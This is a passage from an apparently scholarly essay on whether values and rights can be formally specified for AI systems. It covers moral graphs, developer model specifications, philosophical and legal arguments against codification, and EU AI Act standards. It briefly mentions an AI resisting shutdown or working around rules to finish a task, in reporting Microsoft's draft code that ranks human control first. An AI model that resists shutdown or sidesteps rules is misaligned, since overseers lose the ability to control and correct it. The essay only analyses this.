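Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, adds that human law was not developed with superintelligent agents in mind. Such agents may come to write, interpret and enforce the law that governs them. The court that Bajgar and Horenovsky propose would face a similar danger, because its members would use AI assistants to detect deception by other AI.

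### Richer models of value

Rights and laws mostly set limits. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on what people value within those limits and how institutions fail to track it. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, a platform's software measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each step replaces the previous goal with a proxy. An AI that serves the company perfectly can therefore still fail the user, so the paper proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together.

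Edelman and colleagues blame part of the problem on how people represent values. Preferences inferred from behaviour record that someone scrolled for three hours, but not whether she was interested or addicted. Written principles can be too loose. If a student asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" might mean giving them, refusing, or explaining the concepts. They propose *thick models of value*, which restrict what counts as a value and record how values relate to each other and why people hold them. They compare this to a grammar, which rules out some strings of words without determining what anyone says.

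Their main example is the *moral graph*, a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues tested on questions such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. First, a language model interviews participants about what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" later said that the girl should have a chance to consult trusted mentors. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another becomes wiser in that situation. These judgments become arrows in a graph, and an algorithm finds the values that rank as wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

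This is good evidence that people find the method acceptable, but weaker evidence that the graph records their values correctly. The interview is designed to filter out ideological statements, and a believer could object that following the Bible *is* her value and that consulting mentors is only a means to it. The method also stops short of using the winning values to steer a chatbot. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. A moral graph would also need to be combined with rights, because the values that most people judge wisest could still be bad for a minority.

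### What developers use now

Developers currently specify the behaviour of their models mainly in ordinary language. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a specification that would capture everything people might want). Text that an opaque AI system interprets is at level 2.

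The first version of Claude's constitution, from 2023, already included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, along with others from Apple's terms of service. Kolt and colleagues note that its values conflicted and that it gave little guidance on how to handle the conflicts. The revised constitution of 2026 tries to correct this, but no longer includes those texts. OpenAI's Model Spec instead arranges its rules in a hierarchy called the "chain of command".

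Microsoft's draft code of conduct also relies on priorities. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. When Microsoft published the draft in September 2026, it had not yet used it in training. It plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The ranking clearly determines what a model should do when it could finish a job only by resisting shutdown, but by itself it does not settle whose control counts when a patient tells a robot to stop and her carer tells it to continue.

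Conflicts between written principles are common enough to affect how models behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave twelve models dilemmas in which two legitimate principles conflicted. The models' answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases, and the researchers traced some of the problems to contradictions and ambiguous wording in the specifications. Adding a right to a specification would not prevent such conflicts, since "respect privacy" can conflict with "be helpful" as easily as any other principle can.

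Models also don't consistently follow their developers' documents. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how models should behave, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. They used the developers' own models as judges, so if a model and its judge misread a statement in the same way, the test would wrongly count the answer as compliant. An outside body like the one Bajgar and Horenovsky propose could catch such errors, but governments would first have to agree on who sits on it.

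## Can a formal specification capture what values and rights mean?

Checking that a machine complies with a specification achieves little if no specification can capture the values in question. Philosophers and lawyers give four main arguments that none can. Such an argument might hold against all specifications, only against *complete* ones (which would have to settle every case correctly without a person's help), or only against those that take effect automatically and cannot be appealed.

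### Moral judgment may not fit into rules

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that no set of rules can contain what a good person knows about how to behave. Applied to specifications, the argument is:

1. A specification of a value is a finite set of rules that a machine applies mechanically.
2. However carefully people write such rules, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically strikes the same people as wrong.
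3. This can happen even if nobody has changed their mind, because their understanding of the value was never a set of rules.
4. So no specification captures the value.

McDowell uses kindness as an example. A kind person pays attention to others' feelings, but sometimes sparing them is wrong because the important fact is that somebody else has a right. Someone who cannot recognise those cases is not fully kind, so kindness depends on a sense of fairness and, in McDowell's view, on all the other virtues. If he is right, engineers cannot specify values one at a time and combine them afterwards. He also denies that a virtuous person always weighs reasons against each other. To a courageous person, danger may be no reason at all to run away, whereas in a weighted sum like Osman and d'Inverno's, anything with a weight above zero affects the total.

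Jonathan Dancy goes further in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, arguing that the same fact can be a reason for an action in one case, no reason in another, and a reason against it in a third. He calls this the *holism of reasons*. A promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but it may not be if one has already promised not to keep one's next three promises. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but his sweat gives nobody a reason to do it. If Dancy is right, even a rule that gives only a little weight to keeping a promise will sometimes be wrong.

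Calinescu and colleagues cite Turing's remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that no set of rules can cover every circumstance. Even a rule about traffic lights doesn't cover what to do if red and green come on together. But Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a person or machine works. A machine could therefore behave well even if nobody can state the rules for behaving well. The argument is a reason to doubt written specifications, but not machines that learn a value from examples.

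Learning from examples has its own difficulty, which McDowell takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone who has learned to add 2 writes the series correctly up to 1,000 and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. No finite run of correct answers proves that he was following the rule his teacher had in mind. Likewise, a trained model may pass every test so far and go wrong on the next case. McDowell uses the example to undermine the assumption that consistent judgment must come from some formula. This removes one reason to think that ethics can be codified, but it does not prove that ethics cannot be, since the series in the example does have a formula, which computers apply easily.

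Generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, reply that reasons can vary in a regular way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives Kant as an example. He arguably held that making someone happy counts in favour of an action if the action is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. One rule then describes how the importance of happiness varies between cases. Mark Lance and Margaret Little similarly treat "lying is wrong" as true under normal conditions, and a game where deception is part of the fun does not meet those conditions. A SLEEC rule can state such conditions as defeaters.

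Dancy answers that the exceptions have no obvious end. For example, a promise gives a reason to act unless it was a promise to do something immoral or was extracted by force. He adds that even a complete list would only guarantee that there is a reason somewhere in it, since the absence of force is not itself a reason to keep a promise. The open-ended exceptions are a problem for both philosophers and engineers. The second objection matters mainly to a philosopher who wants to explain what makes actions right, because an engineer can make good use of a guarantee.

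Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that the list of exceptions must end, because people could not reliably judge new cases unless a finite number of considerations worked in regular ways. Critics reply that even wise people may judge badly in completely new circumstances, so their success in other cases does not show that a full set of rules exists.

A machine faces far fewer cases than a person does, because it can tell fewer apart. A care robot with ten yes-or-no measures can distinguish at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ situations at any one moment. A group of patients and carers could in principle judge them all, and a table of their answers would be a set of rules. Most philosophers on both sides accept that some such table exists for morality as a whole, since two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. They do not call the table a principle, because it would be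 enormous and would explain nothing.

The robot's table is short only because its measures leave out a lot. One user may refuse help because she is embarrassed, and another because she is confused. If the robot records both refusals as "no assent", no rule based on its measures can treat the two users differently.

The argument from uncodifiability therefore rules out complete specifications and gives good reason to distrust any weight that stays the same in every context. But it does not rule out a partial specification for a particular job. Dancy calls moral principles crutches at best, which a morally sensitive person would not need. A robot lacks that sensitivity, so a rule that makes it call for help after a fall can be worth having even if the rule is sometimes wrong.

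### No vehicles in the park

Legal terms raise a similar problem even after legislators have agreed on a rule. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general terms *open texture*. The argument against specifications is:

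1. General terms in a law have unclear cases, and nobody can list them all in advance.
2. A formal specification has to put every case either inside or outside the term.
3. So a specification settles questions that the law left open.

A sharper definition of "vehicle" does not solve this. If engineers define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, the rule bans electric wheelchairs from the park but admits a coach and horses. Hart explains that legislators cannot foresee every case and so have not settled what they want in all of them. They wanted a quiet park and were thinking of cars. Until a child arrives with a toy car, they have not chosen between quiet and the child's fun, so an engineer has no decision to translate.

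However, a specification does not have to put every case inside or outside the term. The software at the park gate could have three responses:

- *Refuse* anything on a list of clear vehicles, such as cars and motorcycles.
- *Admit* anything on a list of clear non-vehicles, such as pedestrians and prams.
- *Refer* everything else to the park keeper.

If 1,000 visitors arrive in a day and 30 of them are on neither list, the keeper decides 30 cases instead of 1,000. The designers do not need to find the exact border between clear and unclear cases, because they can keep both lists short and leave more cases to the keeper. Datta and colleagues' program for privacy audits already does something similar when it marks a condition as unknown and leaves it to an auditor.

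Referral has two weaknesses. The first is that waiting favors one outcome. Sileno (2023), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, points out that a system instructed both to do something and not to do it obeys the prohibition if it does nothing. Similarly, a visitor in an electric wheelchair is banned while they wait outside a closed gate. The designers have to choose what happens before the keeper answers, and that choice partly settles the question they meant to leave open.

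The other weakness is that the software can classify a case as clear when people would not. Lon Fuller, a critic of Hart, imagined a group of patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The software would refuse it because it is a truck, without referring the case to the keeper. It might also refuse an ambulance on its way to an injured child. The designers can add an exception for ambulances, but they cannot add one for every such case. They can, however, let anyone at the gate call the keeper, even when the software classifies the case as clear.

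Open texture therefore rules out a complete specification, but not one that refers unclear cases to a person and lets people appeal in the cases it treats as clear.

### Text that people can dispute

Appeal is at the centre of an argument that Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, makes about legal protection in general:

1. Law protects people only if they can dispute how others read it, and if an independent court has the last word.
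2. They can dispute it because text in ordinary language allows more than one reading.
3. Code allows only one reading, which its authors fix before the code affects anyone.
4. So norms in code do not give people legal protection.

Normally a legislature passes a law, officials apply it, and a court can overrule their interpretation. Hildebrandt writes that code-driven law folds "enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke". Terms such as "good faith" and "reasonableness" let courts adapt the law to events nobody foresaw. Programmers can keep adding rules for new events, but she expects they will always lag behind. She also thinks mistakes in the code could lead to so many lawsuits that legislators would restrict the right to appeal.

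*Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity*, a study from Hildebrandt's COHUBICOL project, connects legal protection with the printing press. Printed laws reached readers far from their authors, who could not control how those readers understood them. Somebody had to interpret the text, and others could disagree. The study holds that a norm nobody can contest in court is discipline, management or administration rather than a legal norm.

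Code can also make an agency's interpretation of a rule easier to dispute, because it shows which interpretation the agency has chosen. Suppose a benefits office counts a child as dependent only if the child spends more than half the year with the claimant. A mother who shares custody equally may not learn this from a letter refusing her claim. If the office publishes its code, she or her lawyer can find the condition and challenge it. But she also needs a procedure for challenging it and the power to get the result changed.

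In reply to Hildebrandt, Sileno suggests designing that procedure together with the code. He agrees that nobody can be certain a formalisation is correct and that removing the possibility of dispute would be unacceptable. He proposes *normware* as a third level for describing computer systems, besides hardware and software. Normware is whatever guides behaviour in a system, defines what counts as what, or sets expectations. It includes the rules for resolving conflicts between instructions. Designers who work at this level have to decide who can intervene, under what conditions and with what effect.

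Sileno distinguishes appeals against a decision from the power to quash or overrule the process that produces decisions. Robodebt shows why people need both, since tribunals overturned individual debts while the agency kept using the same method. For the mother who shares custody, a system with both could work like this:

1. The program records which reading of "dependent" it used, and the office keeps paying her while she appeals.
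2. A tribunal can replace the result in her case.
3. If a court rejects the reading, the office has to change the code and recalculate the benefits of every family it affected.

Sileno would call such a program *code-guided* rather than code-driven, because other instructions can override the code. He also warns against having one authority issue a standard encoding of the law for everyone, because organisations could then deny responsibility for their decisions and one mistake would spread to all of them. His paper is conceptual and does not test a working system.

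Hildebrandt could accept much of this. She supports what she calls *legal protection by design*, which includes at least an effective right to appeal, a meaningful explanation of the system's logic and a legal justification for the decision. Explaining how the software reached a result does not justify it, since software can apply an unlawful rule without error. She opposes *legal by design*, which tries to make compliance automatic.

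Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, consider it premature to speak of the "death of law", the complete replacement of law by code that some legal theorists fear. They examine technology that makes breaking a rule impossible or very difficult, such as a golf cart that cannot leave its path. A written rule to stay on the path guides golfers, who can still break it. When the cart enforces the path, norms instead guide the people who design, own and configure the cart, and the law still applies to them. They concede that courts lose some influence over how the law develops, because people who cannot break a rule do not end up in court for breaking it.

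This is a good reason to expect law to survive, but the golfer has still lost the option of breaking the rule when she has good reason to. Suppose she sees someone collapse on the far side of the grass. Under a written rule, she could drive across and plead an emergency if the club tried to punish her. The new cart stops her from crossing, so there is no punishment for her to contest. She could still challenge the club or the manufacturer, but probably too late to help the person who collapsed.

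Ződi and Bódig also leave automated decisions out of their analysis, so they do not answer Hildebrandt's worry about benefits. A formal right to complain does not always bring in a court, either. They note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to handle complaints and give reasons, but largely lets the platforms decide the substance of their rules. Regulators and courts intervene only sporadically.

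Hildebrandt's argument succeeds against specifications that are applied automatically with no chance of appeal. It does not affect a specification that engineers use to test a design, or one whose results a court can overturn. But the appeal has to work in practice. If the office stops the mother's payments at once and the tribunal takes a year to decide, her right to appeal will not help her pay the rent in the meantime.

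### What abstraction leaves out

Selbst and colleagues, who argued that fairness belongs to whole social systems, also warn of a *formalism trap*. People fall into it when they treat a mathematical definition as if it captured everything that fairness means. The argument is:

1. Whether an outcome is fair depends partly on the procedure behind it, on its social setting, and on whether people can contest it.
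2. A mathematical definition of fairness keeps a few measurable quantities and leaves the rest out.
3. So a system can satisfy the definition and still be unfair.

Suppose two benefits offices receive the same claims and refuse the same 100 of them. One office gives each claimant its reasons in advance and reads her reply before it decides, while the other does neither. Any measure that uses only the claims and the results, however sophisticated, gives both offices the same score.

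The reply is that a specification can include the procedure. For example, with time in days:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{refuse}(p,t) \rightarrow \exists s\,\big[\,& s \le t-14 \,\wedge\, \text{reasons}(p,s)\\
& \wedge\, \forall u\,\big(s \le u < t \wedge \text{reply}(p,u) \rightarrow \exists v\,(u \le v \le t \wedge \text{read}(p,u,v))\big)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

In words, the office may refuse person $p$'s claim on day $t$ only if it gave her its reasons at least 14 days earlier and has read every reply she has sent since. This formula distinguishes the two offices even though their results are identical. Other formal work covers more of the social setting. Markovich's logic records to whom someone owes a duty, and Barth and colleagues formalised privacy norms that depend on the roles of sender and recipient.

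However, a wider model introduces new proxies. An official can open a reply and close it without taking anything in, and the log will still show it as read. The office could require a written answer to each point, but officials can write those without thinking, too. Each addition excludes some unfair procedures, but not all of them.

The setting can also change while the specification stays the same. Sileno gives the example of software that learned from past administrative decisions and keeps classifying cases by the old policy after the policy has changed. He notes that the most common machine-learning designs have no proper way to detect such a change. He wants a second level of control to check whether the software's immediate goal still serves its broader purpose. This requires someone to specify the current purpose, but policymakers may prefer to keep a controversial purpose vague.

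Contestability is the hardest part to model. A specification can contain a procedure for changing its own rules, but people can dispute that procedure too. Sileno describes how this works in law. A contract must comply with contract law, which a legislature passed, and voters elected that legislature under rules an earlier legislature made. No designer can build this whole chain into a benefits program, so the program must leave some disputes to institutions outside it.

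Sileno also rejects the idea that a formula could discover a "fairness point" once and for all. He sees fairness as a placeholder for arrangements that depend on history and context and work only if the participants agree to, accept or at least do not oppose them. Such acceptance may explain why an arrangement works, but it does not make it fair, since people also put up with unfair treatment when they see no alternative.

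The formalism trap rules out a complete specification of fairness. It also rules out any claim that a system must be fair because it satisfies such a specification. A partial specification can still state something that fairness requires. If fairness requires a hearing, an office that refuses a claim without giving reasons or reading the reply has treated the claimant unfairly, though giving her a hearing does not guarantee that she is treated fairly.

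## Should formal specification replace regulation or serve it?

Someone must decide what legal force even a good partial specification has. People defend three answers. The first is that technical design can do much of what law does, because nobody has to police a rule that a machine makes impossible to break. The second is that legislators should set the aims and use specifications to carry them out. The third is that decisions about rights must stay with legislatures and courts, which may use specifications only as evidence.

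### Design in place of law

In *Lex Informatica* (1998), the legal scholar Joel Reidenberg argued that the design of a network imposes rules on its users much as a statute does. One of his examples was a labelling system for web pages that let parents and schools set their own filters. Different people could then follow different rules on the same network, without any national law about content. Reidenberg recommended that governments put more effort into influencing technical design and less into direct rules, but he did not expect design to replace law altogether.

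Lawrence Lessig made the idea famous in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He distinguishes four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, prices and architecture, which includes software. A government that wants people to wear seat belts can fine those who don't, run a publicity campaign, encourage cheaper insurance for those who do, or require cars to have belts that fasten automatically. Lessig meant "code is law" as a description and a warning, though people often take it for a recommendation. For example, a publisher's copy protection on an e-book can block even the short quotations that copyright law allows.

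Roger Brownsword comes closest to recommending the first position. In *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), he uses *technological management* to mean designing products, places or processes so that people lose certain options. People then ask only what they can do, not what they ought to do, as when a golf cart is designed so that it cannot leave its path. Brownsword thinks this can be justified, especially to protect the conditions that any human community needs to survive. But he wants the community to authorise it first, and he worries that people who cannot do wrong also lose the chance to choose to do right.

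The case for enforcing rules through design is strongest where courts cannot repair the harm. A court can punish someone who makes a dangerous pathogen but cannot undo the outbreak, whereas a DNA synthesizer built to block production of the pathogen could prevent it. Design also helps victims who never learn they were wronged. A patient's right to sue is of little use if a health app secretly sends her data to an advertiser, but an app that cannot send data without an opt-in protects her anyway. Both examples rely on a rule that engineers can state exactly. Where a rule needs interpretation, design enforces the designer's reading. For example, an automatic gate that enforces a ban on vehicles in a park might stop an ambulance, and the driver may have nobody to argue with.

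### Law with specifications, and law without them

The European Union has used the second approach for products since 1985. Legislation states only *essential requirements*, and technical standards supply the details. For example, the law requires that toys not pose a choking hazard to small children, and a standard gives the dimensions of a test cylinder that parts must not fit inside. Legislators don't need to work out the dimensions, and experts can revise them without a new law.

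Hildebrandt, who insists on an independent court, and Wachter and colleagues, who want judges to keep control of equality law, both support versions of the third position. Their best argument is that a limit on a right must be justified, and whether the justification is good often depends on facts that arise only after someone has written the specification. The person affected also needs a decision from someone other than the rule's author.

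| | Design does the work of law | Law sets aims, specifications carry them out | Rights stay with courts and legislatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate in each case | Immediate once experts have agreed on a text | A ruling can take years |
| Scale | Every copy of the product | Every product that follows the standard | One case at a time, though precedents spread |
| Prevention | Blocks the act | Can find faults before sale | Mostly responds after the harm |
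| Legitimacy | Depends on who authorised the design | Elected legislators for the aims, experts for the details | Elected legislators and independent judges |
| Remedy | None unless someone adds it | Complaint to an authority, or a lawsuit | A court can annul the decision and award compensation |
| Power over the text | Whoever controls the code | Standards committees, subject to official approval | Legislators write it and courts interpret it |

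The second position seems to combine the prevention of the first with the legitimacy of the third. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the main test of whether the second position can do this for rights.

### How a standard creates a presumption

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as software that selects job applicants or decides who gets benefits. Their providers must manage risks, control the quality of data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not define "appropriate" with a number. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill such gaps, in four steps:

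1. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations, for a standard on some of the Act's requirements.
2. Experts in their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, draft it. The public can comment on the draft, and the national members vote on it.
3. The Commission checks the result. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
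4. From then on, a system that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, so authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this moves the burden of proof to public authorities, which must then disprove conformity. A provider may ignore the standard, but it must then show by other means that it meets the requirements. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue that this option hardly exists in practice because it is so costly and risky. Some providers that follow the standards can also avoid an outside assessment. They then check their own systems, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, the sign that a product complies with EU law.

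The presumption covers only the AI Act's requirements, and an authority can rebut it. Even if hiring software follows every standard, a rejected applicant can still sue the employer under discrimination law if the employer uses the software in a way that disadvantages women.

### Can a standard certify respect for a right?

Gornet and Maxwell argue that formal specification cannot replace regulation. A safety standard can state how long a door must resist fire, and a laboratory can test the door. An AI system is harder to test because its behaviour depends on the data and the situation. They see a deeper problem with rights, because a threshold for unfairness would permit some discrimination, which they consider legally unacceptable. Whether a particular disparity violates a right depends on the context, so a judge has to decide.

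Even the choice of measure involves a judgment about rights. Gornet and Maxwell discuss ways of scoring the fairness of face recognition, where a false match can lead police to accuse an innocent person. Suppose two programs produce these false matches per 10,000 comparisons:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Average | Worst divided by best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 37 | 10 | 37 |
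| Program B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The average doesn't show how program A affects the fourth group. The ratio does, but it is unstable. If each of the first three groups had two false matches instead of one, program A's ratio would fall by half, though nobody in the fourth group would be better off. A standard that prescribed only the average would give programs A and B the same score, and program A's maker could advertise that score.

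The objection to thresholds is weaker than it looks, because safety standards also accept some harm. A door that resists fire for 30 minutes will not protect people who need 40. The argument from context is stronger. In the example of the warehouse and office jobs, the disparity could be lawful or unlawful depending on the employer's advertisements. The provider certifies its software before any employer uses it, so no test at that stage can determine whether a particular employer will violate a right.

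The CE mark may give people false confidence. Gornet and Maxwell report that consumers often take it for a guarantee of quality or official approval, but many products carry it based only on the manufacturer's own declaration. Some breast implants and glucose monitors with the mark have turned out to be seriously defective. People could likewise read the mark on an AI system as proof that it respects their rights.

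### Making duties auditable

A standard can still be useful without certifying a right. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the standard turns legal requirements into practical processes that people can verify. Gornet and Maxwell accept such a role for standards. They want standards to define measures, methods and a common vocabulary, and to require companies to disclose the results. Regulators and judges would then decide which measure matters in a given case and which scores are unacceptable.

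The Act's duties on human oversight show how this could work. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone remotely by biometrics, at least two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

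These duties are much stronger than a requirement for a "human in the loop", but an auditor cannot measure awareness of automation bias directly. A standard could require the benefits office to test its reviewers every year with cases that contain known errors, and to report the results. It could also specify how the office picks the test cases, so that two auditors would get comparable results. If a reviewer approves 90 of these cases, the office cannot credibly claim that her oversight is effective. If she approves 15, someone has to judge whether that is good enough when people's rent depends on it. Anyone who set one pass mark for every use would be deciding how much harm claimants must accept.

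The European Commission's criteria for accepting a standard may discourage this division of labour. According to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, a standard must, among other things, leave no room for arbitrary choices and have reproducible tests that demonstrate compliance objectively. A standard that offers five measures of fairness and lets the provider pick one would probably fail. One that requires the provider to calculate and disclose all five might pass, but complying with it would show only that the provider had disclosed them.

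Auditing a process can also miss a bad result, since a company can follow a documented procedure for finding bias and still sell a discriminatory system if the procedure looks for the wrong thing. Records still help when someone independent reads them. An outside auditor with access to the early legal advice on Robodebt could have warned about the scheme before the first false debt was issued.

### One standard so far

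The Commission first requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023. Its request covers ten areas, including risk management, data, logging and human oversight. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

They approved the first standard, EN 18286, in June 2026. It covers quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) connects to Article 17 of the Act. Digital Policy Alert says the standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The other standards were still in development later in October. The presumption of conformity was therefore available for a provider's management system, but not yet for its data, its risk controls or the oversight of its products.

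The Commission considered using an international standard for quality management, ISO/IEC 42001, but rejected it, partly because the standard and the Act define "risk" differently. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A company that expects no lawsuits could therefore rate a discriminatory system as low risk under the standard, even though the harm to applicants is severe. Every procedure in the standard relies on this definition, so the power to set such definitions is valuable.

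Partly because the standards were late, the EU postponed the duties themselves. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out the changes, which appeared in the Official Journal in July 2026:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Those in listed areas, such as employment, education, law enforcement and essential services | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
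| Those in products that already fall under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay also applies to the human oversight duties. This delay counts against one of the main arguments for standards, that experts can work faster than legislators. The EU took about nine months to amend the Act, while the first standard took more than three years from the Commission's request. The comparison is a little unfair, since moving a date is easier than writing a standard. But people have gone without the protection because the law relied on details that did not exist.

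### Who writes the standards?

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, and their employers usually pay the membership fees. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory objects that technology companies are writing the rules for their own products. The group identified 143 participants. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) reports that 54 of them represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, or 55% in total. In questions it sent to the European Commission (2025), the group put academics at 16% and civil society at 9%.

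The European Commission cites a survey with a different result. In a March 2025 questionnaire by a task group within JTC 21, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the total. The two counts may classify people differently, since a consultant might describe herself as independent, and the survey result also depends on who replied. Outsiders cannot determine which count is right, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs her, and the code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent.

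Numbers alone don't show who has influence. An association of small businesses leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps pay for such work, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000 for work on standards of all kinds. The Commission concedes that such organisations struggle with the length and cost of the process.

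Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must have no conflict of interest. The Commission replies that this would exclude the companies that build AI, which have much of the necessary expertise. The need for expertise is a good reason not to ban people from these companies, but it does little to justify hiding who employs them.

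Secrecy matters because harmonised standards have legal force. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that they form part of EU law. In 2024 it held that an overriding public interest justified disclosing four standards that the standards bodies had kept behind a paywall. The Commission reads the 2024 judgment as covering only standards that already have legal effect, which would let drafts and minutes stay confidential. A job applicant could then read the standard that governs hiring software, but not the records showing whether the drafters rejected a stricter one.

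The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work, but suggested how it could make them more transparent. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, but none drafts standards.

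Elected politicians have less control. The European Parliament and the member states can object to a standard after the Commission has published a reference to it, but the Commission decides whether to withdraw that reference. The Act also lets the Commission write its own *common specifications* if a standard does too little for fundamental rights. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so.

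The standards bodies have tried to bring in more expertise on rights. In January 2026, they signed an agreement that gives the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) an advisory role in JTC 21. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC sign a Memorandum of Understanding with FRA* (2026) says the agency will join discussions and submit contributions for an initial three years, with a review every year. FRA says it will bring its research findings and knowledge of fundamental rights. This should help the committee notice when a technical choice affects a right. But the agreement came only five months before the approval of EN 18286, and an advisory role doesn't give the agency power to block a standard. It also doesn't give the people affected by an AI system a say of their own.

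### Assessing the impact on rights

A law can require a procedure instead of fixing a threshold. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify an authority of the results.

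This addresses the problem of context better than a certificate does, because the assessment concerns a particular use. A provider may not know that a benefits office serves many parents who share custody, but the office should, and it can check how the software treats a child who spends alternate weeks with each parent. But the office assesses itself, and Article 27 does not oblige it to consult the parents or to reach any particular conclusion. It could list the risk, promise to monitor it and go ahead. The postponement to December 2027 applies to this duty too.

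The assessment probably would not have applied to Robodebt. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only executes rules that people have defined. Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, which involves no inference. For the same reason, the Act probably does not cover a benefits program that a lawyer and a programmer write by hand in Catala, even though such a program can take money from just as many people.

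The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, published a fuller method in 2024, called HUDERIA. It has four parts:

- *Context-based risk analysis* identifies early on which rights the system might affect, and whether the project should go ahead at all.
- *Stakeholder engagement* brings in the people who may be affected.
- *Risk and impact assessment* considers how serious each harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could reverse it, and how likely it is.
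- *A mitigation plan* sets out what the organisation will do about the harms and how people can get a remedy.

HUDERIA is guidance, so an organisation can ignore it unless a law or contract requires its use. It also doesn't give engineers any properties to prove. But it can supply the outside input that formal methods need. For example, if parents point out the problem with alternate weeks, the team can add it as a concern and use a tool like LEGOS-SLEEC to check whether the rules allow it. Standards could help by making the assessments comparable, as Gornet and Maxwell suggest.

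### The American contrast

Most AI products in the United States reach the market without a federal certificate or any counterpart to the European presumption. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It also tests face recognition programs and reports several measures of their accuracy and fairness. The testing resembles what Gornet and Maxwell recommend, because NIST leaves others to judge whether a particular use is lawful. But companies can choose which score to improve and which to advertise.

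A person wrongly arrested after a program's false match does not have to overcome an official presumption in the program's favour. But federal law did not require anyone to check the program before the police bought it, so her lawsuit may be the first time anyone independent examines how the police used it.
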